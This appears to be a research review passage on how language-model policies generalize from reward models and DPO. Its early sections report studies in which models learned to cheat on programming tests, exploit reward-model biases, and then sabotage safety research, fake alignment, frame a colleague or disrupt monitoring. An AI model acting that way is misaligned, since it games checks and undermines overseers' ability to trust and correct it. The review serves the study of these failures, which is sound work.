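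The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then kept only the honest solutions, checking them with a language model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the instruction to cheat. After fine-tuning, it cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in place during fine-tuning, cheating fell.

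The reasoning in the examples probably explains much of this. The model that wrote them mentioned test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. The model trained on them learned to think about passing faulty tests without being told to, and sometimes it acted on the thought. The researchers also suspected a subtler effect, in which a model picks up traits from text that a copy of itself wrote under the earlier instruction. But the same examples also led to more cheating in other models than fine-tuning that kept the instruction, so this effect cannot be the whole explanation.

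Training on the same examples increased the absolute rate of cheating in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. A model that already reasons about cheating learns little from more examples of such reasoning, and may learn more from the honest answers that follow it.

The training used neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. A reward model that scored only final answers could have a similar effect, because rewarding an answer also makes the reasoning before it more likely. The researchers say their method is almost certainly not why current models cheat. They did not test fine-tuning on the solutions alone, which would have shown how much of the effect depended on the written reasoning.

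In the comments on the experiment, Turner presented it as a success for the idea that reward strengthens whatever produced an answer. Another commenter pointed out that training on an answer makes the written steps before it more likely, but the network may learn to produce the same words through an easier internal computation than the one it originally used. The experiment therefore supports the claim about written reasoning but provides little evidence about the internal computation.

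A third commenter wanted to know how much the result of reinforcement learning depends on the order of training, and proposed following this fine-tuning with ordinary reinforcement learning that never rewards cheating. This would test whether later rewards override what the model learned earlier or the cheating persists, which would mean that the order matters a great deal.

### Exploiting biases that training left out

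In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models. They then had four teams of people investigate the model to help evaluate methods for auditing AI systems. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing about fifty biases that reward models supposedly had, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then used direct preference optimization on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer exploited more of the biases.

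The preference training excluded every example in which any of five biases was relevant, yet it also made the model exploit those five more often. The model had been trained on documents that described them, but no preference pair had rewarded exploiting them.

If the policy had learned only separate habits from the pairs, its behaviour on the missing five should not have changed. The result fits a policy that acts on its beliefs about what reward models favour, which is close to Cotra's prediction. A milder explanation is that the pairs taught the model to do whatever the documents described, regardless of the score. Training on high-scoring answers instead of pairs generalized less well, so the training method also affected what the model learned.

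This policy was trained on documents and examples designed to produce it, so it shows that a policy can generalize this way but not how often policies do. The "reward" was a language model's count of the biases an answer exploited, with no human preferences involved.

### From cheating on tests to broader misconduct

Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved badly in unrelated situations. Some sabotaged safety research or pretended to be aligned. Researchers call this kind of spread from narrow training emergent misalignment. The models learned to cheat because they were rewarded for passing tests, which contained nothing about sabotage. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) lists three measures that worked in the Anthropic study: preventing the cheating, giving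 the model more varied RLHF safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, models learned about possible cheats from roughly 70,000 invented documents, then trained on programming tasks they could pass by using those cheats. The researchers ran each of the two Olmo models twice with different random seeds, and both models learned to cheat. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant had the opportunity to frame a colleague to expand its own role. In another, it could try to block the introduction of a system that would monitor it.

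| Run | Overall misalignment score | Frames a colleague | Disrupts monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Golechha and colleagues did not find consistently high misalignment, and two runs with the same reward, model and documents could produce models that behaved quite differently outside the training tasks. The smaller Olmo model's increase in misalignment was less certain, because a comparison model that could not cheat also became slightly more misaligned. In other runs, models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat, but they wrote reasoning that claimed to solve the problem. These models showed less misalignment outside the training tasks than those that reasoned openly about cheating.

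In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and their models ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time. Without countermeasures, misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat. When the training prompt said cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to. The tests rewarded the same behavior in both cases, so the rewards alone cannot explain the difference.

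They also tried to teach the model the same message before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Misalignment scores for individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents had already raised misalignment on a test involving a monitoring system, but the gap remained when the researchers left that test out.

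Another set of documents gave a more predictable result. It described AI systems that cheat as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents and then rewarded for cheating judged actions this way more often. Neither the documents nor the rewards had this effect alone. The tests the model cheated on contained no moral questions, so the link between cheating and a moral outlook came from the starting model.

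This is strong evidence that the starting model helps determine how a policy generalizes, at least for the one model and one set of tasks that Jose and Stastny studied. Other results are less uniform. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable. The experiment in the post that lists Anthropic's three measures produced no misaligned behaviour, but its models seldom managed to cheat, so they had little to generalize from.

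These studies are only indirect evidence about reward models that track quality, because their tests rewarded bad answers. A reward model that recognised the cheating would not have rewarded it. Still, the results show that a few wrongly rewarded answers could affect the policy's behaviour on other prompts, and that the extent of the effect depends on what the policy associates with those answers.

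### When the policy does better than its reward model

The same freedom can work in the developer's favour. Suppose a reward model scores true answers higher on physics but, because of its raters' preferences, scores agreement higher on tax law. A policy trained only on physics prompts might learn to check users' claims in general, including when someone repeats a myth about tax. The reward model would score that correction below an agreeable answer, but this wouldn't affect the policy because its training included no tax prompts.

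A good habit can even survive on training prompts if the starting model almost never breaks it. Suppose the starting model gives answer B to the window question once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores B 0.85 above A. At an optimization strength of β = 10, the ideal policy would give B 33% of the time. But if training samples only 100 answers, there is a 99% chance that B never appears and so is never directly rewarded. Turner makes the same point about a person who would find a drug extremely rewarding but never tries it. Rewards for agreement on other prompts could still make B more common on this one.

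In the mathematics experiment, the larger Qwen2.5 models could have earned full reward by always choosing the first option, but they mostly kept solving the problems and did well when the order of the options changed. Size alone did not guarantee this, since Llama 3.1-8B largely adopted the shortcut. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the models told that cheating was acceptable learned to cheat from a bad reward but did not become broadly misaligned.

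Developers may be able to encourage this deliberately. Azarbal and others have also worked on the reverse of the method that taught cheating. They generate answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model on those answers under more permissive instructions. The aim is for good behaviour to carry over to prompts that don't ask for it.

None of these experiments had a learned reward model, so none shows a policy keeping a habit that such a model would have given a lower score. Researchers could look for such a case by collecting a policy's answers to new kinds of prompt and picking out those that its reward model scores below an alternative. Experts would then choose the better answer in each pair without seeing the scores. Wherever they preferred the policy's answer, the policy would have generalized better than its reward model, and further training on those prompts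 with the same reward model would tend to make the policy's answers worse.

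## The same preference labels learned as a reward model and as a policy

When a policy generalizes differently from the reward model that trained it, the cause could be a difference in their training data or in the form of the two networks. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes it easier to separate these causes because it trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Researchers can train two copies of the same base model on the same pairs, one as a reward model and the other as a policy.

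*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler substitute for RLHF that trains the policy without having it generate any answers. One of the paper's motivating examples resembles the church window question. The researchers wanted a model to recognize a misconception that half of people hold, without repeating it in half of its answers on the subject.

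### Reading a reward off a policy

The derivation starts from the formula for the ideal policy, in which training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β·r) and then rescales. Taking logarithms and solving for the score of answer y to prompt x gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + (1/β) · log Z(x)

The first term, called the implicit reward, is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before. Rafailov and colleagues write this constant as β, the inverse of the optimization strength. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss compares two answers to the same prompt.

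DPO uses the implicit reward in the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a reward model's score. If a rater chose B over A, the loss is

−log σ((1/β) · [log(π(B) / π₀(B)) − log(π(A) / π₀(A))])

Training on each label makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In the church window example, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward of the false answer B exceeds A's by 0.85, the same gap an ordinary reward model would learn. If the starting model gives B 30% of the time and A otherwise, the trained policy gives B 50% of the time at β = 1 and 93% at β = 4. Ideal reinforcement learning against that reward model would give the same result.

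The implicit reward measures a change in probability, so it can favour an answer that the policy seldom writes. If the starting model gave B only 10% of the time, training at β = 1 would raise this to 21%. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes that the ideal policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability, which is false in cases like this one. The algebra doesn't seem to need that assumption, because the log-ratio still has the right sign. But the objection is a useful warning against treating a policy's implicit reward as a description of what it usually writes.

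Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can express any reward in this form, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. In practice, though, an implicit reward exists only after training, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. A developer can find and correct a bias in a separate reward model before training a policy on it, but with DPO the bias is already in the policy by the time anyone can measure it.

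### Why a separate reward model should add nothing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a policy through a reward model and training it directly on the preference pairs give the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. This holds however few pairs there are. A reward model learns about the raters' choices only from the pairs, and scoring new answers adds no human judgments. By a general result from information theory, going through a reward model can therefore lose information about the raters but can't add any.

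Real training may not meet these conditions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies a policy network too limited to represent the ideal policy. With such a network, the reward that DPO learns depends on how often raters compared each pair, and some mixes of pairs push the policy in the wrong direction. This happens even with unlimited labels from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

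If raters only compared A with B, the policy's loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities it gives A and B, not on how much probability it gives a third answer that no rater saw. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) includes an example in which such an answer can take almost all of the probability without raising the loss. A separate reward model would at least score that answer, though the score could be wrong.

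Swamy and colleagues found that a separate reward model helped in practice. They trained open Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. To keep the comparison fair, they used DPO both to train a policy directly on the original preference pairs and to train one with the help of a reward model. For theVersion with a reward model, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, this policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than that of the directly trained policy. The reward model could also improve a policy already trained with DPO on the same labels.

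### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

These gains would make sense if the separate (explicit) reward model judges new answers better than the implicit reward does. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each one in both forms on three preference datasets. They then measured how often each form picked the labelled winner on new pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The table averages the results over the three language models.

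| Training labels | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| Anthropic's raters | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback (labels from GPT-4) | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

On familiar data, the explicit reward model won 52% of the comparisons, which is close to chance. On the other datasets, it won more than 90%. The average gap there was about 3 percentage points, and the largest was 7.

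One exception was the smallest model, which scored higher on RewardBench in its implicit form (60%) than in its explicit form (56%) when trained on Arena votes. The explicit form was 6 to 7 points ahead after training on either of the other two datasets. Lin and colleagues tuned each form separately, so the two also had different training schedules.

A gap of a few points can still matter when a policy is trained on the scores. Lin and colleagues used each type of reward model, explicit and implicit, to rank a small policy's answers over two further rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 on a standard benchmark rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

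The implicit reward of a public Llama model trained with DPO scored 55.4 on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences. Two explicit reward models built on Llama models of the same size scored 64.7 and 68.0. The three models were trained on different data, so the difference between implicit and explicit rewards may explain only part of the gap.

### Meaning and wording

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in how each form computes its score. An explicit reward model applies one extra layer to the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit reward model adds up the log probabilities of the answer's individual tokens.

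One analysis covers a simplified case in which training changes only the last layer. In an explicit reward model, a label raises the score of any new answer whose representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so the label can raise the score of an answer that shares no words with the chosen one. In an implicit reward model, a label makes particular tokens more probable. The probabilities at each position must add up to one, so other tokens that would fit there, including synonyms, lose probability. A label in favour of "sure" can therefore lower the score of "certainly".

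In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues took prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and labelled short replies that agreed as better than ones that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank the original replies perfectly. On replies with new wording, such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training on one set of words had reversed the ranking of their synonyms.

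They then trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either 2,000 chat pairs or 1,000 mathematics pairs.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
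| Mathematics | Mathematics, different dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit form was better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. It lost this advantage when the subject changed, and after training on chat, the implicit form was 10 points better on mathematics and code. Neither form generalizes better as a rule, and Razin and colleagues left open why the explicit form lost its advantage.

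The results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues on familiar data. Both studies used UltraFeedback, but the gap on new pairs from it was about 11 points in the study that trained on 2,000 pairs and less than 2 in Lin and colleagues' study, which trained on roughly 100,000. The difference may arise because a larger set covers more ways of phrasing each idea. If so, implicit rewards should depend most on wording where labels are scarce, as they would be for any single myth, such as the one about window glass.

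### Whether judging is easier than writing

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and some researchers had suggested that this is why implicit rewards do worse. An explicit reward model only has to identify good answers, whereas a policy trained with DPO also has to generate them.

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward can rank answers accurately even if the policy hasn't learned to write good ones. Suppose the starting model answers correctly one time in a million, and training doubles the probability of every correct answer while hardly changing the rest. At β = 1, every correct answer then has an implicit reward 0.69 higher than every wrong one, but the policy still answers correctly only two times in a million.

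They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. After training on 1,000 examples, a model with 1 billion parameters told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time in its implicit form and 98.0% in its explicit form, but it could not produce a single correct route. The result shows that having to write answers doesn't necessarily make a model worse at judging them, though it still might on other tasks, since the puzzle is artificial and the model small.

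Swamy and colleagues asked why policies trained using a reward model wrote better summaries than policies trained with DPO alone. They found evidence against five explanations.

| Proposed reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers provide new information | The reward model labels them using only what it learned from the original pairs |
| DPO fails to keep the policy close enough to its starting model | Both routes used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
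| Additional examples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of examples made almost no difference |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The reward model still helped when every training summary came from one model |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar answers better | They do, but they also judge familiar ones better, which itself needs explaining |

They acknowledge that these tests can't fully exclude the first four explanations. They keep the explanation that a simple rule can be enough to judge an answer even when writing a good one is complicated. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to pick the right turn at every square. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule that fits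 the labels, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by that rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels for complicated reasons.

If this is right, a reward model should stop helping when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and the reward model raised its win rate by at most about 1 point. In the second, they replaced the preference labels with ROUGE scores, which count words shared with a reference summary. A model has to know the reference summary to judge by that standard, so it could just write that summary out. The reward model gave no improvement in this case.

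The second result also fits the explanation based on wording, because ROUGE rewards particular words, so relying on them should not hurt performance. The first result is harder to explain that way, since a two-word summary still has synonyms. However, the labels for two-word summaries came from GPT-4o, and the change of task may have affected more than difficulty.

Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing may explain why one method produces better policies than the other, but they deny that it explains why implicit rewards are less accurate. Swamy and colleagues had counted this lower accuracy among the facts their explanation predicts.

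### Carrying a finding from one form to the other

In these experiments, models trained from the same base model on the same labels made different judgments depending on how they turned their internal representations into a score. A bias measured in a reward model may therefore be stronger, weaker or absent in a policy trained with DPO on the same pairs.

Suppose most of the agreeable answers that raters preferred began with "You're right". An explicit reward model might learn to favour agreement in any wording, while a policy trained with DPO might mostly learn to write that phrase and otherwise agree with users no more often than before. The policy would then have picked up less of the raters' preference for agreement. But if the raters had also preferred accurate answers, the policy could have picked up less of that preference too.

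The accuracy of implicit rewards also differs between versions of DPO. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), the implicit rewards of two variants, one of which added ordinary supervised training to the loss, lost more accuracy than those of the other methods. Some findings hold for both reward models and policies. For example, the split between Llama and Gemma over freedom and love appeared both in trained reward models and in rewards computed from language models' probabilities.

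These studies tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on English chat, summaries and school-level mathematics, so the gaps could be smaller or larger in the models that companies now deploy. The studies also counted a judgment as correct if it matched the dataset's label, and many of those labels came from GPT-4. They therefore can't show whether the reward model or the policy is more likely to copy a mistake that human raters share. Researchers could test this by training both on crowd labels and comparing their choices on pairs where experts and crowd raters disagree, using both the original and a paraphrased version of each pair.

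Researchers can also compute an implicit reward for a third case, the policy in ordinary RLHF. Lamparth and colleagues show that, for an ideal policy, this implicit reward matches the reward used in training, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Comparing the implicit reward with the reward model's scores on prompts not used in training would show where a real policy had generalized differently from its reward model.
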